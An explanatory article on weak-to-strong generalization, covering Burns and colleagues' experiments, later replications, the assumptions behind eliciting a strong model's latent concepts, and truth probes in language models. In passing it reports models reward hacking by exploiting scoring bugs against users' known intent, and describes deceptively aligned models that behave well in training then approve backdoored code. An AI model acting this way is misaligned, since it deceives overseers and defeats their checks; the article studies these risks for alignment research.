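# What weak-to-strong generalization assumes about a strong model's latent concept of the intended task

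## Weak-to-strong generalization and the reason given for it

Weak-to-strong generalization is an effect in machine learning in which a capable model trains on the answers of a less capable one, errors included, and ends up better at the task than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named and reported the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). They wanted a way to study a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most alignment methods need a person, at some point, to judge whether a system has done well, and some work may be too difficult for people to judge.

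Developers usually build an AI assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and many skills. Finetuning is a much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, which fits the network to a particular job. For assistants, much of the finetuning relies on people comparing two responses to the same request and marking the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

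RLHF works as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A rater could not tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly, but the reward model would have to learn these things from the ratings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses almost the same example and adds that models already produce vast amounts of code. The same problem arises outside code. For example, a casual chess player who knows the rules still can't tell whether a grandmaster's quiet pawn move is brilliant or a blunder.

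### The experiment

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to test, and nobody could have graded its answers if they had. Burns and colleagues instead used an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor and supervises a much larger model. They chose tasks with known answers so they could check the results.

Researchers first finetune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels (a label is the answer that goes with a training example). The weak supervisor's answers to a fresh set of examples, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. The researchers then finetune a large pretrained model, the strong student, only on the weak labels. For comparison, they finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, which represents the best the large model can do on the task.

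One of the language tasks is a set of simple science questions. Each example pairs a question with one candidate answer, which the model has to classify as correct or incorrect. The small model trains on half of the examples with their true labels, then labels the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is correct. The large model trains on that second half using those probabilities as labels, and nothing in its training data shows which labels are wrong.

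All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared the same general architecture and pretraining data. They were base models, which have only been pretrained. The largest took roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Supervisors near the bottom of the range performed at about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

To put different tasks on one scale, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between weak supervisor and strong ceiling that the student covers:

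$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student reproduced its supervisor's answers exactly, including the mistakes, and 1 if it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. It is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

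Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. A supervisor at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% also give 0.5, though the student gains only one point. Computing PGR also requires correct labels, both for the ceiling and for the test. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that these will be missing for the superhuman tasks they ultimately care about. Without them, no one could use PGR to check whether the training had succeeded.

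### What the 2023 experiments found

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the absolute numbers belong to history. The differences between tasks are more interesting.

The effect was strongest on language. Burns and colleagues used 22 public datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar matters, all converted to yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. Even with very weak supervisors and students that had many orders of magnitude more compute, PGR came out above 20%. It rose with the size of the supervisor and also with the size of the student, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. This was plain finetuning on weak labels, with no special technique. (An extra term in the training objective, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, raised the median PGR for the widest gap from about 25% to nearly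 80%.)

Results on chess were more mixed. The model had to give the best first move in puzzles from lichess.org, with 50,000 puzzles for training the supervisor and another 50,000 for it to label. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. For a fixed supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning, which means the weak labels had reduced the model's existing ability at chess. Training in stages helped, with a small model labelling puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. The same method gave only small improvements on the language tasks in preliminary runs, and none in reward modelling.

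Of the three tasks, reward modelling had the weakest results. The student was trained on the comparisons OpenAI had used for ChatGPT's reward models, and had to predict which of two responses a human labeller had preferred. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. This is the paper's discouraging result, because reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks that developers rely on for alignment. The "correct" label in this task is also a person's preference, so a perfect score means agreement with human raters and is little evidence of how the model would do on cases the raters could not judge well.

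The students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, recovering anywhere from most of the gap to hardly any of it. Burns and colleagues concluded that researchers can make progress on the problem, and that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They listed the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling among their unexplained results. OpenAI released code for the experiments and announced a $10 million grants programme to encourage others to work on the subject.

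### Later tests on open models

The GPT-4 family is not open to outsiders, so the effect first had to be tested in models anyone can download. *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by the interpretability team at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, found it there too, using a model with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) to supervise one with eight billion (Llama 3 8B). PGR was positive on 21 of 25 datasets, and the other four were uninformative because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. Attempts to improve on the basic recipe mostly failed. Relabelling the data with the trained student and starting again made no consistent difference, and the confidence term beat the standard objective on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The team also pointed out that even if a model happens to generalize in the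 right direction, somebody has to verify this with a signal more reliable than the supervision it was trained on.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran a larger set of experiments, with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks. On average, the large models started at 75.1% accuracy. The small supervisors scored 79.2% after finetuning on correct labels, so "weak" here refers to a model's size rather than its starting accuracy. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the large models to 82.5%, and training on correct labels raised them to 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46, similar to what Burns and colleagues found on language tasks.

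PGR tends to be lower on harder tests. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), built three harder tests: predicting which chat response people prefer, checking solutions to maths problems, and checking code. They took care to remove patterns that would let a model guess the label without doing the task, and some of the test data was harder than the training data or came from different sources. Most established methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. On the chat data, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods and reached 0.23. That is better than the 0.1 in the original reward-modelling experiments, though the models and data differ too much for a close comparison.

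The same study then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, working as automated researchers. After 800 cumulative hours they had a method with a PGR of 0.97 on the chat data. Anthropic reports that the same method reached 0.94 when applied to maths and 0.47 when applied to coding. These figures are striking, but the automated researchers had an advantage that supervisors of a superhuman model will not have. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR score computed from those labels. When the human team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

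Other work changes what the supervisor provides, or where the student has to perform. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), the student trains on a smaller model's full worked solutions rather than bare answers. A seven-billion-parameter maths model trained this way by a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher far outperformed both the teacher and its own performance before the training. On one set of competition problems, it also beat a copy trained directly by reinforcement learning. A worked solution carries much more information than a yes or no, so this setting is more favourable than the original. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the data differ in kind between training and use, the plain method often leaves the student worse than its supervisors, a negative PGR. The paper's own method,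 which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, did considerably better under those conditions. The plain method's failure is a problem for the analogy, because the aim is to train a model on what people can judge and then rely on it where they can't.

### Why a student might outdo its supervisor

The basic effect holds up, at least on tasks that resemble the training data, but it is odd because the training objective rewards the student for matching the weak labels. A student that matched them perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues note that a strong model could simply learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included, and they did see some of this. Whatever makes the student better than its supervisor has to come from something other than the labels.

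Burns and colleagues attribute weak-to-strong generalization to pretraining. A strong pretrained model should already have good representations of the tasks that matter for alignment, so the supervisor doesn't need to teach the task. It only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows", and labels with some mistakes may be good enough for that. The same idea underlies the strong ceiling, which they describe as everything the strong model knows about the task.

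Researchers use linear probes to give a slightly more precise meaning to the claim that a neural network "knows" something. As a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to sort cases, for example into true and false, using a weighted sum of those numbers, while the network itself stays fixed. If the probe sorts new cases well, the activations contained the information in a form that is easy to extract.

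Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used both ideas to check the claim about pretraining. They took hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through pretraining) from two open models of about seven billion parameters, Pythia and OLMo, and trained each checkpoint on weak labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor. The task was to predict preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The student failed to surpass its supervisor over roughly the first 15 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. It did surpass it at later checkpoints, and the gains eventually levelled off. The network was the same size throughout, so size alone does not produce the effect; the student has to have learned something first. Yao and colleagues also found that checkpoints on which linear probes did well made good students, with an R² (the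 share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for) of about 0.90 in the best case. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their students were linear classifiers on top of a frozen network and so were very similar to the probes by design.

Goel and colleagues tried to separate the gain due to elicitation from the gain due to the supervisor's teaching by sorting the test questions. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling got right, the student was correct 71.9% of the time, and it could hardly have learned those answers from the supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, the student was correct 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to knowledge that the small model had and the large one lacked, though some of the 42.2% is probably luck, because two finetuned copies of one model will not fail on exactly the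 same questions. They also found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. Elicitation therefore seems to account for much of the effect, but "no need to teach" is a bit too strong even for these tasks.

Burns and colleagues raise a further doubt, which they call pretraining leakage. The text GPT-4 trained on very likely includes simple science questions, or similar ones, with people's answers. It would not include people demonstrating a superhuman skill, so such a skill might be harder to elicit, and the experimental results may be better than those in the future case the experiments are meant to model. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that uses images without category labels. The supervised models still performed much better than AlexNet.

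That is evidence that a model can have a useful concept nobody labelled for it. The million lines of code are a harder case, because the model would need a concept of "does what the user asked" that stays accurate on programs no person can follow. Burns and colleagues have no experiment for that case, but their intuition is that a model that can generate complicated code should also represent internally whether the code faithfully follows the user's instructions.

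## Four claims inside the assumption

The intuition about complicated code involves a step from what a model can do to what it represents internally, and another from there to how it will answer after training. Each step could be wrong on its own, and code security is a convenient example for examining them separately. Burns and colleagues list it among the abilities people might try to elicit from a superhuman model, which would be asked whether a program has serious vulnerabilities or backdoors and whether it is safe to run.

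Imagine a company whose reviewers label programs "secure" or "insecure". They catch ordinary flaws, such as a login form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, where it can run as a command (an SQL injection). They miss subtler flaws, and they can't follow the longest programs at all. The company trains a strong model on their labels and wants to rely on its verdicts for the programs its reviewers can't follow. The argument that this will work has four premises and a conclusion:

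1. Representation claim: before it sees any labels, the model already has a latent concept of security, an internal distinction that sorts programs as the task requires.
2. Salience claim: this concept is easier to elicit than any rival concept, meaning any other distinction that fits the reviewers' labels about as well.
3. Selection claim: training on the labels makes the model answer by the security concept and not by a rival.
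4. Intent claim: on programs the reviewers can't judge, the concept gives the verdicts they would endorse if they understood the program.
5. Conclusion: labels with mistakes in them are enough to get good verdicts on programs beyond the reviewers.

Burns and colleagues don't lay the argument out this way, but all four premises appear in their paper. The representation and intent claims address the same question for different programs. Researchers can look for a concept only with programs whose status somebody knows, so the representation claim covers those programs and the intent claim covers the rest.

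### Evidence that a model has the concept

A model's ability to do a task is limited evidence that it has the relevant concept, because it may succeed without one. For example, a model might write safe database code because nearly all the good examples in its training text use the same safe idiom. It would reproduce that idiom much as it reproduces correct spelling, without distinguishing secure programs from insecure ones in general. The representation claim would then be false, and there would be no concept for the later claims to refer to. Training would settle on a substitute such as "resembles a published vulnerability", which could be easy to elicit and still miss every new kind of flaw.

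A model can also have the concept and not use it. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activations on matched pairs of secure and insecure code and took the average difference as a "security" direction. They tracked that direction while the models wrote code and found that the activations often indicated a flaw as the model was producing it.

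Other results suggest that the concept may not have the form the labels assume. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight open models on C programs, each program in a vulnerable version and a repaired one. They scored linear probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that had to tell one type of flaw from another had a median score of 0.877. Probes that had to say whether a single program was vulnerable peaked at 0.648. Yet when the researchers compared the two versions of the same program, one direction in the activations ranked the vulnerable version as riskier in 87–88% of pairs. These models seem to carry "A is riskier than B" in a more accessible form than "A is insecure", and the company's reviewers supply only labels of the second kind. (A repair usually adds something, a length check for example, so part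 of that 87% may reflect what patches look like. "Looks patched" would make a very good rival concept.)

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on four types of flaw in Python and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. For all five models, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61–67% of cases. When asked for a written yes or no, the models gave the same answer for both versions 72–97% of the time. But when Wiryadi replaced the written answers with the models' probabilities for "yes" and "no" after step-by-step reasoning, the probe's lead was statistically significant for only one model.

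None of these models had more than 33 billion parameters, and much stronger systems now find previously unknown vulnerabilities on their own. It's unclear how the concept changes with size. Melo and colleagues saw almost no difference between models of about 7 billion and 15 billion parameters, but *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that probes for vulnerable code worked better on larger models.

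More basically, probes show what a researcher can decode from the activations, which the model may not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in image models that count objects. It replaced the activations at one position with activations from another image. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, though probes recovered little about the count.

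A probe can also learn a distinction from its own training labels instead of detecting one that the model makes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes "control tasks", in which researchers assign meaningless labels to words and probes often still predict them well. For reasons like these, Harding proposed in 2023 that a system represents something only if it uses information about it to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses and partly adopts this criterion.

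Weak-to-strong generalization might not require the model to use this information already, since finetuning could connect it to the model's answers. But information that a model never uses is unlikely to be the concept that is easiest to elicit. Another experiment by Wendlinger and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence than the probe scores. They added the security direction to the activations while models were writing code, and the code became more secure. The clearest evidence against the representation claim would be a low strong ceiling. If even a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels can't judge new kinds of flaw, there is probably no concept for weak labels to pick out.

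### Why labels leave the concept open

Even if the model has a concept of security, the labels can't single it out. If 20 programs have no label, there are 2²⁰ (over a million) ways to sort them into secure and insecure, and every one is compatible with the reviewers' labels. Reviewers could label more of the programs they can follow, but that wouldn't determine how to classify the ones they can't.

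The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the classic illustration in 1955. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colors for the first emerald someone examines after *t*. The company has the same problem with a rule that passes a program if it is short enough to follow and secure, or if it is too long to follow and neatly written.

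Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" for being more complicated than "green", because simplicity depends on the language. If "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) are the basic words, then the definition of "green" has to mention a date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) accepts this point, but adds that people who choose basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions.

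Goodman's own solution was that people prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it to make predictions, which he called entrenchment. Similarly, a pretrained network already has distinctions that helped it predict text, and finetuning can reach them with small changes. So when weak labels work, they do so because of biases the model already had, and the salience claim is that those biases favour the intended concept. This isn't guaranteed, because a network's entrenched distinctions may differ from ours. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's puzzle to image classifiers, which can rely on features that people find incomprehensible.

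In one respect the company is worse off than the emerald researcher, whose evidence fits "green" and "grue" equally well. "What the reviewers would say" fits the company's labels better than a true concept of security does, because it also matches the reviewers' mistakes. The intended concept therefore has to be easier to elicit, by enough to make up for its worse fit.

The salience claim could be false while the others hold. The model may have a good concept of security, but "uses a well-known library" may be much easier for it to apply. A training method that penalized this shortcut might still get the model to answer based on security, but someone would first have to know about the shortcut. Evidence against the claim would be that a model needs many more examples, or much larger changes to its parameters, to learn the true labels than to learn labels based on a rival concept. Burns and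 colleagues suggest that eliciting a salient concept should not require changing the model much, though they list a good definition of salience among their open questions.

### Answering by the concept

A model can have a readily available concept of what people want and still not act on it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on test tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rules out the explanation that the models misunderstood what users wanted. The models showed that they knew they were going against users' intentions, and they disavowed cheating when asked. Evidence that a model understands a task therefore supports the representation claim, and perhaps the salience claim, but does not settle the selection claim.

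In the code example, a simple question might bring out the model's concept of security, which would make the salience claim true. But suppose the reviewers always approve programs that use a certain encryption library, even when the programs use it wrongly. With enough examples, the model could learn to approve those faulty programs too. The model would still have the concept, and a probe might find it, but the model's answers would repeat the reviewers' mistake.

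*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) derives a failure of this kind mathematically. In its model, the student's knowledge consists of a set of latent concepts, and the target task is a particular mixture of them. Training on weak labels produces a biased estimate of the target, even if the labels are cleaned up first. The paper instead proposes identifying the concepts and then using the weak labels to work out how to combine them. This requires a second set of examples with correct labels, which the company may be able to supply for short programs but not for the ones it is worried about.

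Researchers can at least test selection where correct labels exist. It is failing if the student repeats its supervisor's particular mistakes more often than its own error rate would explain, or if further training improves its fit to the supervisor's labels while its accuracy falls.

### Verdicts nobody can check

The intent claim can fail even if the earlier claims hold. Suppose the model's concept of "secure" is "no human attacker could break in", which it learned from decades of writing about human attackers. This concept gives the right answer for every program the reviewers can check. Then the company submits a huge program with a weakness that only an AI system could find and exploit. The model's concept would classify the program as secure, but the reviewers would call it insecure if they understood it.

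No probe or test on the checked programs would have revealed the difference, because the two concepts agree on all of them. Direct evidence against the intent claim has to come from cases that become checkable later, such as when researchers find a flaw in software that everyone had considered safe. Even then, that evidence covers only one case, and the company wants to rely on the model for cases nobody has worked out yet.

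### The assumptions Burns and colleagues list

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues set out the assumptions behind their proposal to align superhuman models this way. They do not consider these "necessarily valid assumptions by default", and they call for work to validate them, make them true or limit the harm if they are false.

The assumption closest to the argument above is that the concepts people care about are natural to the future model. On this assumption, the model has some concept, such as honesty, that would be enough for alignment (the representation claim); the concept extends to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands (the intent claim); and it is natural enough for eliciting it to be feasible (the salience claim). One reason for optimism is the natural abstractions hypothesis, that many different learners arrive at the same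 concepts. The assumption largely leaves out the selection claim, since ordinary training on weak labels may still favor a rival over a concept that people could feasibly elicit. Burns and colleagues discuss that danger elsewhere in the paper, warning that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

Another assumption does concern selection. They assume that base models will be highly intelligent without having long-term goals, and so will not be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its trainers want in order to pursue some other goal later. It could have an excellent concept of security and use it throughout training, then approve a program with a backdoor once its verdicts mattered. The assumption covers models fresh from pretraining, not those already trained further to carry out long tasks.

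Weak-to-strong generalization also assumes that elicited concepts are robust enough to optimize against, or that alignment will need only a little optimization. This is a stronger assumption than the intent claim, because a concept could be accurate on nearly all the programs people write and still fail when another model searches for programs the concept wrongly classifies as acceptable.

Two further assumptions limit the gap between supervisor and student across which the intent claim must hold. Burns and colleagues expect models to be only somewhat superhuman for long enough to finish the alignment work, and they expect such models to be capable of doing that work. The gap might then be at most, say, four orders of magnitude of effective compute, well within the range of their experiments.

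Finally, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" assumes that researchers can align a model well enough for it to do research without causing a catastrophe, without first settling the hard philosophical questions about human values. This makes the intent claim easier to satisfy, because it has to hold only for concepts on which people largely agree. Most reviewers would agree that an SQL injection vulnerability is a flaw. But there may be no single verdict for the model's concept to match on a messaging program that gives the police access. Some reviewers would call that access a backdoor and others a legal requirement, and understanding every line of the code might not change their minds.

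## Representations of truth in language models

Simple factual truth is an easier case for testing the representation claim than backdoors, because it's hard to say what concept of a backdoor a model should have if reviewers can't agree on what counts as one. People agree that Bhopal is in India, they can generate thousands of such statements from a table of cities, and the answers are almost certainly in a pretrained model's training data. Truth would also be an unusually useful concept to find, because overseers could turn almost any question into a statement, such as "this program has a backdoor", and check whether the model's activations represent it as true.

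### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with statements they know to be true or false, usually about half of each. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations in a chosen layer at the end of the statement, because the models in these studies read from left to right and the activations at earlier words can't reflect later ones. Each statement becomes a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

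The probe is a direction in that space along which true and false statements separate. The simplest way to find one is to average the points for the true statements, average the points for the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

For a new statement with activations $x$, the probe computes the weighted sum $\theta \cdot x$ and classifies the statement as true if the sum is above a threshold. A common alternative, logistic regression, finds the weights whose predicted probabilities best fit the labels. Researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about another topic, because a probe trained and tested on cities might detect something specific to cities.

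Researchers test whether the model uses what the probe finds by changing the model's activations, which is called steering. They add $\theta$ to the activations while the model processes a false statement and check whether the model then treats the statement as true. Subtracting $\theta$ should make it treat true statements as false.

### The experiments of 2023

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect a system that only predicts text to represent truth. Keeping track of which statements are true can help it predict the next words. For example, a writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by saying that this is a misconception from the past, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by going on to other planets.

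Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including chemical elements, animals and companies, then trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe. Using the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B, two open models from Meta. Prompting OPT directly with a few labelled examples gave about 54%, barely better than guessing. The classifier did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, reaching at most 64% accuracy, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell adjusted its threshold.

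In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to use a model's hidden information about truth to change what it writes. They trained a separate linear probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between words) in LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch people who hold common misconceptions. The best probe could tell true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time, which Li and colleagues put at about 40 percentage points above the accuracy of the model's own answers. Part of that gap may exist because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

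For steering, they chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's activations in the "truthful" direction as the model wrote each word. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA finetuned to follow instructions, this doubled a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Random directions made almost no difference to LLaMA-7B. The truthful directions also improved its accuracy on three other question sets, by 1.5 to 4.7 points. But stronger shifts made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. In a comparison where each method could use only 5% of the questions, steering raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting example answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%.

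The most careful of these early studies, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on plain statements written from fixed templates. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. It's difficult to see what the two sets of statements have in common other than truth.

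Truth probes might only be detecting how probable a statement is as text, since true statements tend to be more probable. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements, where true statements tend to be less probable. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of such statements, so the truth probes must be detecting something else.

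Their steering test gave the model two labelled examples, then a statement about a Spanish word to label TRUE or FALSE. Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of steering false statements towards truth is then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. The same measure applies to steering true statements toward FALSE. All the directions in this table came from text other than the Spanish statements.

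| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is strong evidence that these models use the direction. The probes in the second row classified the Spanish statements about as accurately, but their directions had much less effect on the 13-billion-parameter model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction. In the last row, a direction for likely text, which isn't a truth direction, still changed many of the answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true Spanish statements also tend to be probable (the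 correlation is 0.95), but they list the result among their open questions. At the least, it means that successful steering doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

### Truth or something that goes with it

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's could fail on negated statements. They rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30B and got 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. When the training data contained neither negations nor scientific facts, accuracy on negated scientific facts was 37–41%, which is below chance. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not once the statements were negated.

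A year later, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They found that two directions account for most of the truth-related variation in Llama 3 8B. A general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in every kind of statement. A polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. They approximate a statement's activations as

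$$a \approx \mu_{\text{topic}} + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

Suppose researchers train a probe only on affirmative statements by subtracting averages. In this model, it will point along $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements, however, the change from false to true is along $t_G - t_P$. How well the probe separates negated statements depends on the product of the two:

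$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, which would produce below-chance results like Levinstein and Herrmann's. Their probes weren't linear, so the match is only approximate.

Training the probe on both affirmative and negated statements and separating the two directions fixes this problem. Bürger and colleagues' probe, trained this way, was 94% accurate on topics it hadn't seen, and it also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the negation failure came from the training data and that the models had a more general representation of truth.

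Levinstein and Herrmann also object more broadly that a probe learns to predict labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they can settle. Many other properties coincide with truth on those statements, such as "true and easily verified online", "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". Researchers can rule out some of these properties by choosing statements carefully, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that they can't rule out all of them and still label the statements correctly. They add that if some labels are wrong, a property like "commonly believed" could fit the labels even better than truth does. This concern applies to weak-to-strong generalization, where some labels are always wrong.

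Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements about cities remained separable after they removed both of their truth directions from Llama 3 8B's activations. The model therefore has features that correlate with truth on one topic, as well as a general truth direction, and a probe trained on too narrow a set of statements could rely on the topic-specific features.

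### Whether truth directions transfer

Weak supervisors usually label answers to questions, whereas these studies use one-line statements. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded answers. By their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" is a correct answer but not a true statement.

There is considerable evidence against a single direction for whether an answer is correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on a mixture of tasks did substantially worse on a task that was left out. Combining the directions from six other tasks didn't recover the direction for the missing task either. The activations clustered by task, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was secondary.

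*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found much the same in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. It compared the directions for correct answers on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. No pair exceeded 0.31, and in Llama 3.1 8B the largest value was 0.10 in magnitude. That is more than the 0.016 or so typical of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but far too small to indicate a shared concept of correctness. Directions can also differ for reasons unrelated to truth, so the loss of accuracy on new tasks is the more worrying result.

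One possible explanation is that probes detect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. A recall detector would work well on facts such as capital cities, but it could fail whenever a model confidently recalls a mistake, and it would help little on questions whose answers nobody has written down.

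Truth probes can also fail in conversations where a model plays a character. Bürger and colleagues tested their probe on role-play, such as an estate agent who is asked about insects in a house with a hidden termite problem. The probe correctly classified 94% of 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful. But each scenario came in two versions, one with an incentive to lie and one without, so the prompts partly indicated which replies would be lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, used a stricter test, with 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes it tested failed, especially when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

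When a language model plays a conspiracy theorist, it may represent both what the character believes and what is true, and a truth probe may detect the character's beliefs instead of the truth. Anyone who wants to use the model's own concept of truth needs to be able to tell the two apart.

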